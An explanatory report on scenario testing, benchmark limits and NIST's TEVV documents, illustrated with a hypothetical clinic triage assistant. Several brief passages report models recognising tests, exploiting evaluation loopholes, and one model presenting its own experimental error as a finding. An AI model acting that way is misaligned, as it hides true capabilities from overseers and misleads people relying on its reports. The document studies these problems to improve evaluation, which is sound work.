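# Scenario-based testing of deployed AI systems, benchmark testing, and NIST's approach to test, evaluation, verification and validation

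## Benchmarks, scenarios and the four parts of TEVV

Scenario-based testing checks an AI system in situations like those in which it will be used. A tester writes down who is using the system, what they send it, the circumstances, and what would count as an acceptable result, then runs the system and compares its output with that result. Benchmark testing, the more familiar practice, scores an AI model on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare models. Both are part of what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, calls test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). TEVV covers everything an organisation does to find out whether an AI system meets its objectives.

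A hypothetical network of clinics can illustrate these terms. It uses an AI assistant to label each of the 2,000 messages that patients send through its online portal every day as emergency, same-day or routine. Sixty of the messages are emergencies. Patients writing in a second language send 300 of the messages and nine of the emergencies, or 15% of each. Nurses read the messages in the order the assistant sets, so an emergency labeled routine waits behind almost everything else. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey with case studies, gives the real-world reason for automatic sorting, which is that staff cannot read every incoming message in time.

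### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. In the clinics, it is a language model that receives text and returns a label. The system is the model plus its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and interface, and the people who work with it. The clinics' system includes the written definition of an emergency, the patient record that the assistant can look up, the software that arranges the queue, and the nurses.

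The model can label a message about chest pain correctly while the system fails, for instance because the queue on the nurses' screens refreshes only once an hour. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (July 2025), an outline for a future standard, gives a similar example from security. If an organisation wants to measure its system's security but examines only the model, its findings leave out the infrastructure the model runs on.

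A component and the full system can also score differently. In a case study on portal messages in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a small language model trained to judge urgency got 81% of the labels right on artificially generated messages, while the assembled pipeline got 76% right on a run of 50. Fifty messages are too few to show that assembly caused the drop. Still, the pipeline's figure is closer to what a clinic would experience, although it doesn't account for the nurses' role.

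### One exam question and one patient message

A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many medical benchmarks consist of exam questions, and an invented one might read as follows:

> A 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for 40 minutes. His electrocardiogram shows ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF. Which artery is most likely blocked? (A) left anterior descending, (B) right coronary, (C) left circumflex, (D) left main.

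The answer is B. Every model gets the same question, and a program can mark the reply.

A scenario describes a situation of use in which someone tests a system, and specifies the user, the input, the circumstances and an acceptable outcome. The following scenario for the clinic assistant is also invented. The user is a 61-year-old woman with diabetes who writes in a second language. Her message, with the subject line "Refill", reads: "Hello, I need again the sugar tablets. Also my chest is heavy since yesterday, first on stairs, now also when I sit. Maybe bad food. Thank you." It arrives at eight on a Monday morning, when several hundred messages from the weekend are still unread. The outcome is acceptable if the assistant labels the message an emergency and it appears at the top of the nurses' queue within a minute.

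Both items concern the heart, and a model could easily get the first right and the second wrong. The exam question gives the findings in professional language and tests knowledge. The patient's message mentions the danger sign only after a request for tablets, and she has already explained it away. The scenario requires the model to recognise the sign and the message to reach a nurse quickly. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a plain-language guide, warns against generalising from any single benchmark, because the same AI system may do very badly once the tasks change even slightly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* similarly describes benchmarks as a common tool that is useful when time, expertise or money is short but cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

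Benchmarks and scenarios differ in the claim that the result has to support. A benchmark result has to support the claim that one model outperforms another at a task, while a scenario result has to support the claim that a particular system behaves acceptably where people rely on it. Benchmarks can cover patient care as well as exam questions. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark in which models rank pairs of patient portal messages by urgency. This is close to the clinics' own problem, since their nurses work through a ranked queue. It is still a benchmark because it is a common yardstick for models, and a good score on it doesn't establish what happens in this network, with its queue software and its patients. Anyone could likewise turn a set of scenarios into a benchmark by freezing it, publishing it and scoring many models on it.

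The message about the tablets also illustrates most of the terms testers need. Its requirement about the label and the queue is a pass criterion, a rule fixed before the test that determines which outcomes are acceptable. The person, program or model that applies the rule is the grader. The message tests for a failure mode, a specific way a system can go wrong, described so that people can recognise it when it occurs. In this case, the failure would be sorting by the first request in a message and overlooking a symptom further down. Patients writing in a second language are a subgroup, a part of the users or cases for which testers measure performance separately. An edge case is a rare or extreme situation that is still within the intended use, such as a message from a patient describing a reaction to a drug that the clinics prescribe twice a year. The collection of scenarios that the clinics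 maintain for their assistant is its scenario suite.

### Where scenario testing came from

Software testers borrowed the idea of scenarios from military planning. In the early 1960s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, described states of the world in which competing weapons systems or strategies would have to perform, according to a history quoted in Cem Kaner's *Scenario Testing*. Kaner, a specialist in software testing, defines a scenario as a coherent story about how someone uses a program or tries to. The story has a setting, people with goals, and a sequence of events. A good scenario is credible, fairly complex and easy to evaluate, and if the program failed it, someone with influence would demand a fix.

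That last attribute addresses a practical problem. Testers could spend a week building an elaborate test and use it to find a fault, only for colleagues to object that no real user would ever do such a thing. Kaner's remedy in *Pattern* is to base the tests on actual use, for example by drawing on customer support records. Kaner also places scenario tests late in the process, after each feature has worked on its own, to check whether the program can do real work for an experienced user.

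The same work describes two weaknesses of scenario testing. The technique does not guarantee coverage, and Kaner reports that scenario-based test efforts commonly exercise only about 30% of a program's lines of code. Complex tests also produce results that people misread. Glenford Myers had earlier described a set of ineffective tests in which 35% of the bugs that users reported had already shown up in a test, but the tester had missed them or failed to see their importance. Both problems also apply to AI testing. A suite made up of chest pain cases leaves strokes untested, and a vague pass criterion lets a grader accept a bad answer.

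Automated driving contributed the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a developer intends a system to operate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a draft United Nations regulation, lists what manufacturers must describe: geographic limits, the type and condition of roads, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. Test scenarios come from within the stated domain, and a car approved for dry motorways in daylight is not approved for a snowy village at night. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets out how to specify the domain, and companion standards cover the vocabulary of test scenarios and a framework for judging safety with them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports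 that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules include a shared method of validation.

The concept also applies outside driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is part of any claim about a deployed AI system and shouldn't be treated as a qualification to add afterwards. "The assistant finds emergencies" is therefore an incomplete claim. The clinics would have to say that it finds them in typed messages from their own patients, including those who write in a second language, on days with about 2,000 messages. Photographs of rashes and transcripts of phone calls would fall outside that domain, and evidence about typed messages would not apply to them.

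"Scenario" also has looser uses. Some software engineers use it to mean a use case (a generic description of how a user reaches a goal) with the data filled in. Kaner finds this too thin because it leaves out the user's motives. NIST has used the word for something much larger. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) defines scenarios as the context in which structured evaluation activities take place. Its three scenarios, TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, are each a whole task for which participating teams build an application. In the narrower sense, Meal Planner would contain thousands of scenarios, such as a parent who mentions a child's nut allergy and later asks for a week of packed lunches.

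### What the four words mean

In NIST's outline, the four words in TEVV stand for different kinds of thing, not a sequence of steps. Evaluation, the umbrella term, means using a documented method to determine whether, or to what extent, something meets documented criteria. The findings can be numbers or descriptions. When the clinic network decides whether the assistant is fit to set the order of the nurses' queue, everything it does to find out is evaluation, including interviewing nurses and reviewing old complaints.

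Testing is one method of evaluation. The outline defines it as the strictly specified determination of one or more measurable characteristics by a repeatable procedure. The clinics test the assistant when they run it on messages that senior nurses have already labelled and count the matches, or when they send it a full day's 2,000 messages within an hour and time the replies. Running the scenario about the tablets is also a test if the input, circumstances and pass criterion are precise enough for someone else to repeat it. An interview with a nurse may reveal more than a test, but it doesn't meet this definition.

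Field testing fits this definition awkwardly because ordinary users use the system for their own purposes in realistic conditions, so nobody can specify in advance what they will type. It is still clearly evaluation, and a particular reason to use it with language models is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will look too good.

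Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks whether the developers built the system to its specification. Validation checks whether the system meets the requirements of its intended use. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on testing car software, summarizes validation as "Are we building the right system?" and notes that testing can serve either goal.

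Suppose the clinics' contract with the vendor requires the assistant to give every message one of the three labels within ten seconds, and to agree with a senior nurse on at least 95% of an ordinary day's messages. The vendor tests the assistant on a day's 2,000 messages. It labels all of them in time, and 1,920 of the labels (96%) match the nurse's, so it passes verification.

The clinics then look at the 80 mismatches and find among them six of the day's nine emergencies from patients writing in a second language, all labelled routine. The assistant fails validation because the clinics bought it so that emergencies would reach a nurse first, and for this group it usually doesn't do that. The vendor met the contract, and further checks against it would not have exposed the fault, because it allowed 100 mismatches a day without restricting which messages they could be. An assistant could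 also fail verification but still meet the clinics' needs, for example if it found every emergency but took twelve seconds to label each message. The nurses might never notice the delay.

Verification and validation also require different knowledge. A vendor can verify a system using its specification, but NIST notes that validation requires knowing the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will use the system. According to the same outline, this knowledge tends to be split between developers, who understand the model but may never see how customers use it, and users, who know their own requirements but lack the developers' technical insight.

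*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses, defines "test" and "evaluation" differently from NIST. It treats a test as an inexpensive pass-or-fail check on a single case that gives the same result every time, and an evaluation as a scored assessment over many cases. Under these definitions, checking that the assistant returns one of its three permitted labels would be a test, and measuring its agreement with nurses would be an evaluation. Under NIST's definitions, both are tests and therefore also evaluations. Both usages are acceptable, but a buyer who reads that a vendor has "tested" a product should find out which meaning the vendor intended. NIST's definitions are not final. With its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), it asked the public in August 2026 for comments on how to define these terms.

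The NIST outline calls evaluation results time-bound, especially for AI, because a system's surroundings change and some systems change too. Drift is the usual name for a change over time in inputs, users, surroundings or the system that makes earlier test results less applicable. In the clinics, drift could be a flu season that fills the portal with reports of fever, or a vendor replacing the model in June after the clinics validated the old one in March.

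## What a benchmark score can and cannot tell a deployer

Suppose the clinic network is choosing among ten language models for its assistant, and every vendor quotes a score on a public benchmark of medical questions. The scores are free and a sensible place to start, but the clinics can't tell from a score of 96% what will happen in the nurses' queue.

### What a score is good for

Once someone has written a benchmark's tasks and scoring rule, a program can run it on each new model with little further human work. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 58,752 answers from 18 models and had another model mark them. The clinics' nurses could not read that many messages to decide on one purchase.

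Fixed tasks also make results repeatable. If the vendor replaces the model in June, the clinics can run the same questions on the old and new versions under the same settings, and a large difference in the scores almost certainly comes from the model. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, says shared code and standard datasets let AI researchers confirm or refute results quickly. Nguyen also warns that this reproducibility is fragile, because two implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform quite differently. A buyer should therefore prefer scores from one tester who ran all the models to scores that each vendor obtained for itself.

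The main purpose of a benchmark is comparison. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) lists fairness, repeatability, cost-effectiveness and transparency among the criteria for a good one, and notes that benchmark results often guide the purchase of supercomputers. The clinics could use a medical benchmark the same way, to cut ten models to three before asking senior nurses to spend days labelling messages. In this screening, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't tell a heart attack from indigestion in a clearly worded question is unlikely to do so in a muddled one, but a model that can still needs to be tested on muddled questions.

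A fixed benchmark also shows progress over time. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects, in which human judges compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

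### Why a high score can overstate the ability

The term "evaluation gap" commonly refers to the difference between an AI system's performance in tests and its performance in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law. These cases help identify the causes of the gap, but they can't show how common it is.

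One cause is that the model may have seen the test during training. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, which can easily include a public benchmark. Von Laszewski and colleagues write that large language models are known for memorising static benchmarks, so their scores differ drastically from their real-world performance. A model trained on the exam question about the blocked artery, together with its answer, can choose B without any knowledge of cardiology, but it can't have been trained on a message that a patient has yet to write.

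Even a benchmark that no model has seen can become saturated, which means that the best models answer nearly every question correctly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a benchmark's ability to separate leading systems then depends disproportionately on a small number of hard questions. If all ten of the clinics' candidates get the same 480 of 500 questions right, the clinics are comparing them on only the other 20. The difference between 97% and 98% is five questions, and those five might all concern rare genetic disorders.

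A test can also measure something other than the ability in its name, which researchers call a failure of construct validity. For example, a vendor might present a model's score on medical exam questions as skill at triage, when the questions measure medical knowledge. That inference is often reasonable for people, because a doctor who passes a cardiology exam can usually recognise a heart attack in a patient's letter, but it is much less safe for models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the capabilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

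Across 19 kinds of elementary task, Kelly and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.64) between human and model accuracy, so models tended to do worse on the tasks that people found easier. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The researchers chose tasks on which models sometimes fail, which may exaggerate the pattern. Still, a buyer can't assume that a model that does well on tasks people find hard will also do well on tasks they find easy.

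Mondal and Bhardwaj give two examples of measures that were poor proxies for what people cared about. Code-writing systems with high scores on coding benchmarks still introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions. A healthcare algorithm optimised for insurers' costs rather than patients' need for care, and it enrolled too few Black patients.

These problems get worse when people treat a benchmark score as a target, because a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well (Goodhart's law). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare AI models trained with a benchmark in mind to a high school student whose teachers teach to the SAT. The problem is older than language models. Von Laszewski and colleagues warn that hardware vendors may optimise their machines for the standard benchmarks and neglect new problems that the benchmarks don't capture.

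This can happen without anyone cheating. The clinics' contract requires 95% agreement with a senior nurse, and 1,940 of the day's 2,000 messages are not emergencies, so the vendor can gain far more agreement by teaching the assistant to separate same-day messages from routine ones than by teaching it to find emergencies. Models can also game a test themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

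### What 96% accuracy can hide

Suppose none of those problems applies, and the assistant labels 96% of the clinics' messages correctly, as it did in the vendor's test. The clinics still can't tell from the score which 80 messages a day it mislabels. Three imaginary assistants could perform as follows on the same 2,000 messages.

| Assistant | Emergencies missed | Other errors | Accuracy | Emergencies found |
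|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80 | 96% | 60 of 60 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 96% | 30 of 60 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 97% | 0 of 60 |

If all of Assistant A's errors are false alarms, the nurses have 140 messages marked as emergencies, more than half of them wrongly. The false alarms waste time, but every real emergency is near the top of the queue. Assistant B has the same accuracy but misses half of the day's emergencies. Assistant C has the highest accuracy of the three, but it never uses the emergency label.

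Something similar happened with Epic's sepsis model, which is widely deployed in hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model had strong results in internal validation, but Mondal and Bhardwaj report that in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases and wrongly raised alerts on 18% of patients. At that miss rate, the clinics' assistant would overlook 40 of the 60 emergencies each day.

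An average across subjects can also hide which model is better at a particular one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A software company that chose by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its own work.

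This weakness is fairly easy to fix if the tester publishes more than one number. The clinics could ask each vendor for the share of emergencies found and the number of false alarms, and ignore overall accuracy.

### Right once and right every time

A benchmark score usually records how often a model is right when it gets one try at each task. Humanity's First Exam instead measures whether models get easy tasks right every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote short tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a task only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Four people then tried each task with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers dropped any task that fewer than three of them solved. After more checks, 136 families of four tasks remained, for a total of 544 tasks in 20 categories.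 Each family contains one of the original tasks and three close variants that require the same ability but change details such as names or layout.

Every model attempted every task six times. Suppose a model succeeded in five of its six runs on a task. Its one-try accuracy on that task is 5/6, or 83%. If four of the six runs are picked at random, at least one is certain to be correct. The chance that all four are correct is only 33%, because there are 15 ways to pick four runs from six and five of them leave out the failure. The strictest measure multiplies the chances of four correct runs for each of the four tasks in a family, to estimate the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right.

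The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. Nearly all of the 18 models could solve at least one task in practically every family, so a test that allowed retries would have made them look almost identical.

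About half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from tasks that it sometimes got right. A single run will expose the first kind of failure but can easily miss the second. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four tasks. If the assistant handles one message about chest pain correctly, the clinics therefore have only limited evidence that it will handle the next one, which will use different words.

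The 86% is not an estimate of how the clinics' assistant would perform, because the researchers selected tasks that models fail. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, while the clinics' messages are text. On families with no images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure. The volunteers got 91% of their tasks right, but they were not held to the same standard, since they tried only the original tasks, once each.

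Some of the errors would also occur in text, though. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a detail that the researchers had changed, and so solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise. The message about the sugar tablets could lead to a similar mistake because it looks like an ordinary refill request.

Retries don't help the clinics, because each message gets one label. Suppose the assistant has a 98% chance of labelling each emergency correctly, and its errors are independent. With 60 emergencies a day, it will miss 1.2 a day on average and catch all of them on only about three days in ten.

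### From test items to real work

In a comparison of benchmarks that use tasks from paid work, Epoch AI points out that the Remote Labor Index draws on real projects, while experts devised the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents. This makes the Remote Labor Index more realistic. A doctor who invents patient messages for a benchmark would probably write more clearly than patients do, and might never think to mention a symptom in a message with the subject line "Refill".

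The proportions of each message type matter as much as the wording. Assistant B finds half of the emergencies and labels about 97% of the other messages correctly. On a benchmark with equal numbers of emergency, same-day and routine messages, it would score about 82% if its other errors were spread evenly. At the clinics, where emergencies are 3% of the messages, it scores 96%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer needs to know the proportions to interpret either one.

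Most benchmarks also test a model without the system that will surround it. Kelly and colleagues gave their models no instructions beyond the task, no search and no tools, so that the results would reflect the model alone. Even then, the settings had a large effect. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strictest measure at high reasoning effort, which lets a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, and 63.1% at low effort. Because extra reasoning costs money, a vendor could quote the first figure and deliver the second. In supercomputing, von Laszewski and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between test and use. Administrators often reserve the whole machine for the benchmark, while its users later have to share it and wait in a queue.

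Epoch AI tried to avoid these problems by testing models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues judged the output by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

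If a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision every time, so the scores don't mean the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A partial-credit score can be fairly high even when the work contains an error like this one that would spoil the whole experiment.

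In the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks. None met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. Even the highest benchmark scores available didn't mean that a model could do an Epoch employee's work.

These figures reflect one organisation's tasks and standards, so they wouldn't transfer to a clinic. Epoch's approach may still be worth copying because it can also show when a model is ready for a task. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

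### What NIST's draft and blind tests can repair

NIST has addressed some of these weaknesses in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and some in a testing programme. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST calls the practices preliminary in the accompanying notice, last updated on 10 February, so anyone writing them into a contract should check for a final version.

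The draft has three parts, each corresponding to a common problem. The first covers defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, where problems of construct validity start. If the clinics write down "find emergencies in our patients' messages" before they look at any benchmarks, they are less likely to settle for a benchmark of exam questions. The second covers running the evaluation, which relates to the fragile reproducibility that Nguyen describes.

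The third part, on analysing and reporting results, is clearly needed. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch looked at eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Better reporting would at least let outsiders tell a sound benchmark from a bad one. But the practices are voluntary, and NIST asked for views on when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. It expects to publish separate guidelines on some of those other kinds.

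The programme is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026. *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains how it works. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them all in a closed environment, using the same data and metrics, and publishes the results. The developers haven't seen the test data, which directly addresses the problem of test items leaking into training. Kelly and colleagues took a similar precaution when they released 112 of their 544 tasks and kept the rest private.

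AITE also accepts data from organisations that want to know how leading models do on their own task. The clinics could in principle supply labelled messages and get back measurements for several models without running the tests themselves, which would partly solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But the first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, though NIST plans to add more, and a clinic network would have to settle questions of patient privacy before sending anything. Keeping test items secret is also only a partial defence against Goodhart's law. Vendors can't memorise hidden items, but if they can submit new versions repeatedly, they can learn from the published scores which changes raise them.

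Even with a perfect benchmark, the clinics would still have work to do. Such a benchmark would use real, secret and correctly labelled patient messages, give every model many attempts, and score emergencies separately. But it would still test a model without the clinics' queue software, and its messages would date from the months when they were collected. It also couldn't determine how many false alarms the clinics should accept to catch one more emergency, because that depends on how many nurses are on duty and what else they have to do.

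It also wouldn't measure how the assistant changes the nurses' behaviour. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure utility, which they define as how much using a system changes a person's ability to achieve a goal. A very accurate assistant could do badly on that measure. If nurses come to trust its ordering of messages and stop glancing through the routine ones, the few emergencies it misses might wait longer than they would have before the clinics bought it. To find out, the clinics would have to time how long emergencies wait for a nurse with and without the assistant.

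## What NIST's TEVV documents ask for

NIST's guidance can help the clinic network plan a better test than the vendor's, but it doesn't list tests to run or set a score to reach. The four most important documents are all voluntary. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers AI risks in general, and the Generative AI Profile (2024) applies it to systems that produce text, images or other content. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) is the outline that supplied the definitions of the four TEVV terms. The TEVV-Athlon Framework (AI 200-2, August 2026) offers a method for building an evaluation.

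| Document | Status | Main use for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final; NIST is revising it | Deciding when to test and what to record |
| Generative AI Profile | Final | Recognising weak evidence from tests before release |
| TEVV outline | Outline of a draft standard | Turning objectives into requirements and methods |
| TEVV-Athlon Framework | Initial public draft; comments closed on 6 October 2026 | Building an evaluation around one organisation's aims |

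Readers looking for later versions may need to search for "SI", short for "super intelligence", which NIST's pages now often use in place of "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition unchanged, as Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explain in *What's In A Name?*. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* traces the agency's work on "SI" back to fingerprint identification systems in the late 1960s, so the term doesn't mean machines that surpass people. Document numbers can change too. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against AI systems as SP 2400-102; earlier editions were numbered AI 100-2.

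### Testing at every stage of a system's life

NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework at the direction of Congress, for organisations of every size and sector. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. At the clinics, governing would include naming the person who can switch the assistant off. Mapping would mean working out who writes to the portal, including patients who write in a second language, and what could go wrong. Measuring would include counting the emergencies that the assistant misses, and managing would mean acting on those misses.

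The Framework has TEVV tasks for each stage of a system's life. During design and data collection, testers check the assumptions behind the system against the context in which people will use it. The clinics might have two senior nurses label the same 200 messages separately, because if the nurses disagree about what an emergency is, no assistant's answers can match both sets of labels. During development, testers assess the model. At deployment, they check the assembled system, including its compatibility with other software, user experience and legal compliance. Once it is in operation, they monitor it, retest it periodically, have experts recalibrate it and track reported errors.

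Some faults are visible at only one of these stages. For example, assessing the model would never reveal that the nurses' queue refreshes hourly.

Under Measure 2.3, one of the numbered items in the Measure function, an organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. A test on tidy messages from another hospital would be weak evidence for the clinics, and a test on last month's messages, sent through their own queue software, would be much better. Under Measure 2.5, organisations document how far their results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. The vendor's figure of 96% should therefore come with a note that it rests on one ordinary day's typed messages, only nine of which were emergencies from second-language patients.

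Measure 2.4 covers monitoring in production. Monitoring is hard enough that NIST has a separate report on it, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues.

Other items concern the quality of the measurement. Under Measure 1.1, organisations start with their most significant risks and record any that they can't or won't measure. Measure 1.3 calls for independent assessors, or internal experts who didn't build the system, to take part in regular assessments. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), summarises the Measure function in four recommendations, one of which is to review test procedures and metrics regularly. Such a review should rule out the clinics' target of 95% agreement with a senior nurse, because the assistant met it while missing six of nine emergencies from second-language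 patients.

None of these items includes a threshold. NIST doesn't specify how closely test conditions must resemble deployment or how many emergencies an assistant may miss, so two clinics could both follow Measure 2.3 and do very different amounts of testing.

In the Generative AI Profile, NIST warns that current pre-deployment TEVV for generative AI may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the context of use. For example, NIST says that a good result on a professional licensing exam doesn't guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that profession. It also cautions that findings from laboratories and benchmark datasets may not carry over to real conditions, and advises against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal assessments.

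In a sales demonstration, for example, a salesperson might type in five emergencies and the assistant might label all five correctly. An assistant that misses one emergency in five would still pass that demonstration about a third of the time, and the salesperson probably chose messages that had worked before.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Framework, and NIST says it is working on a revision. The 2023 text lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and the revision could affect that passage. Even if it does, the emergencies that the assistant missed would give the clinics reason to measure its performance for second-language patients.

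### From objectives to methods

The 2025 outline covers how to turn an organisation's objectives into tests it can run, which the Framework largely leaves to the reader. NIST proposes that organisations first agree on their objectives with the system's stakeholders, then derive requirements from those objectives and choose methods that can determine whether the system meets the requirements. Budgets, skills and technical limits constrain the choices throughout.

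The clinics' objective is for a nurse to see every emergency quickly. From this they might derive a requirement that at least 95% of emergencies, counted separately for first- and second-language patients, reach the top of the queue within a minute. They could check this by running several weeks of labelled messages through the complete system. Their actual contract instead required 95% agreement across all messages. The mistake was in the step from objective to requirement, so even a perfect test of agreement would not have corrected it.

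Typical requirements concern security, prevention of injury, misuse, privacy, quality and performance. NIST accepts that some objectives can't be treated this way, and that TEVV methods may never fully address heavily debated ethical questions. For example, the clinics can measure how much longer patients with mild complaints wait when the assistant raises more false alarms, but they can't determine by measurement whether catching one more heart attack justifies that delay.

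For other objectives, evaluators must choose between richness and consistency, because narrow measures tend to be more reliable but can miss much of what evaluators want to know. NIST's example is user satisfaction, which evaluators can split into metrics that a program collects or assess as a whole with a survey. The clinics would face the same choice in measuring nurses' trust in the assistant. They could log how often nurses open messages out of order, and a repeat count would give the same number, but some nurses might do this out of habit rather than distrust. Interviews would reveal the reasons, but two interviewers might come away with different impressions.

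### Why AI systems are hard to take apart

Engineers usually make complicated software manageable by dividing it into units, testing each one, and then testing how the units fit together. The outline gives several reasons why this works poorly for AI. Models are complex even on their own, and nobody can review all of their training data. Models also behave unpredictably, so it is hard to reason about how one will affect software built on it.

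Suppose the clinics' record lookup returns the correct record for every patient, and the model correctly labels a message about chest pain when it sees the message alone. Both components pass their tests. But one patient's record mentions a history of panic attacks, and when the model sees that record too, it labels the same message as routine. The failure appears only when someone runs the two components together on a patient with that history.

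NIST also points out that a system can seem to work well in one evaluation and do worse in deployment, where people interact with it differently. People and the system can also influence each other. For example, if nurses correct the assistant's labels and the vendor trains the next version on those corrections, that version could pick up a habit of tired nurses on the night shift.

Each added factor also multiplies the number of possible situations, which soon exceeds what any budget can cover. To cover 20 kinds of complaint, two language groups, four age bands, three positions for the symptom in the message, three levels of queue traffic, and patients with and without a record, the clinics would need 2,880 scenarios to try each combination once. A nurse who spent two minutes checking each outcome would need 96 hours. Most of the combinations would be uninformative, so the clinics would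 have to choose which ones to test, and NIST wants evaluators to explain such choices.

NIST concludes that many findings will be probabilistic. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and some characteristics of systems built on language models probably can't be established with complete certainty. An honest report on the assistant would therefore give the rate at which it found emergencies in a sample and explain how the testers drew the sample, without guaranteeing that the assistant will recognise any particular emergency.

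This makes documentation more important than in ordinary software testing. Under the outline, evaluators should report what they could and could not measure; how accurate, generalisable and uncertain the results are; which circumstances affected the results; and why they made their main choices. They should also explain how the results' applicability might change over time. If a vendor gives the clinics only a one-page certificate with a percentage, it omits nearly all of this information.

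### The slow route to a standard

NIST plans to draft a proposal for the TEVV standard rather than issue the standard itself. It calls the proposal a "zero draft", meaning a thorough text that it writes with public input before a standards committee starts work. NIST will submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee shared by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, members will develop it by consensus. NIST expects to have no more influence from then on than a typical contributor.

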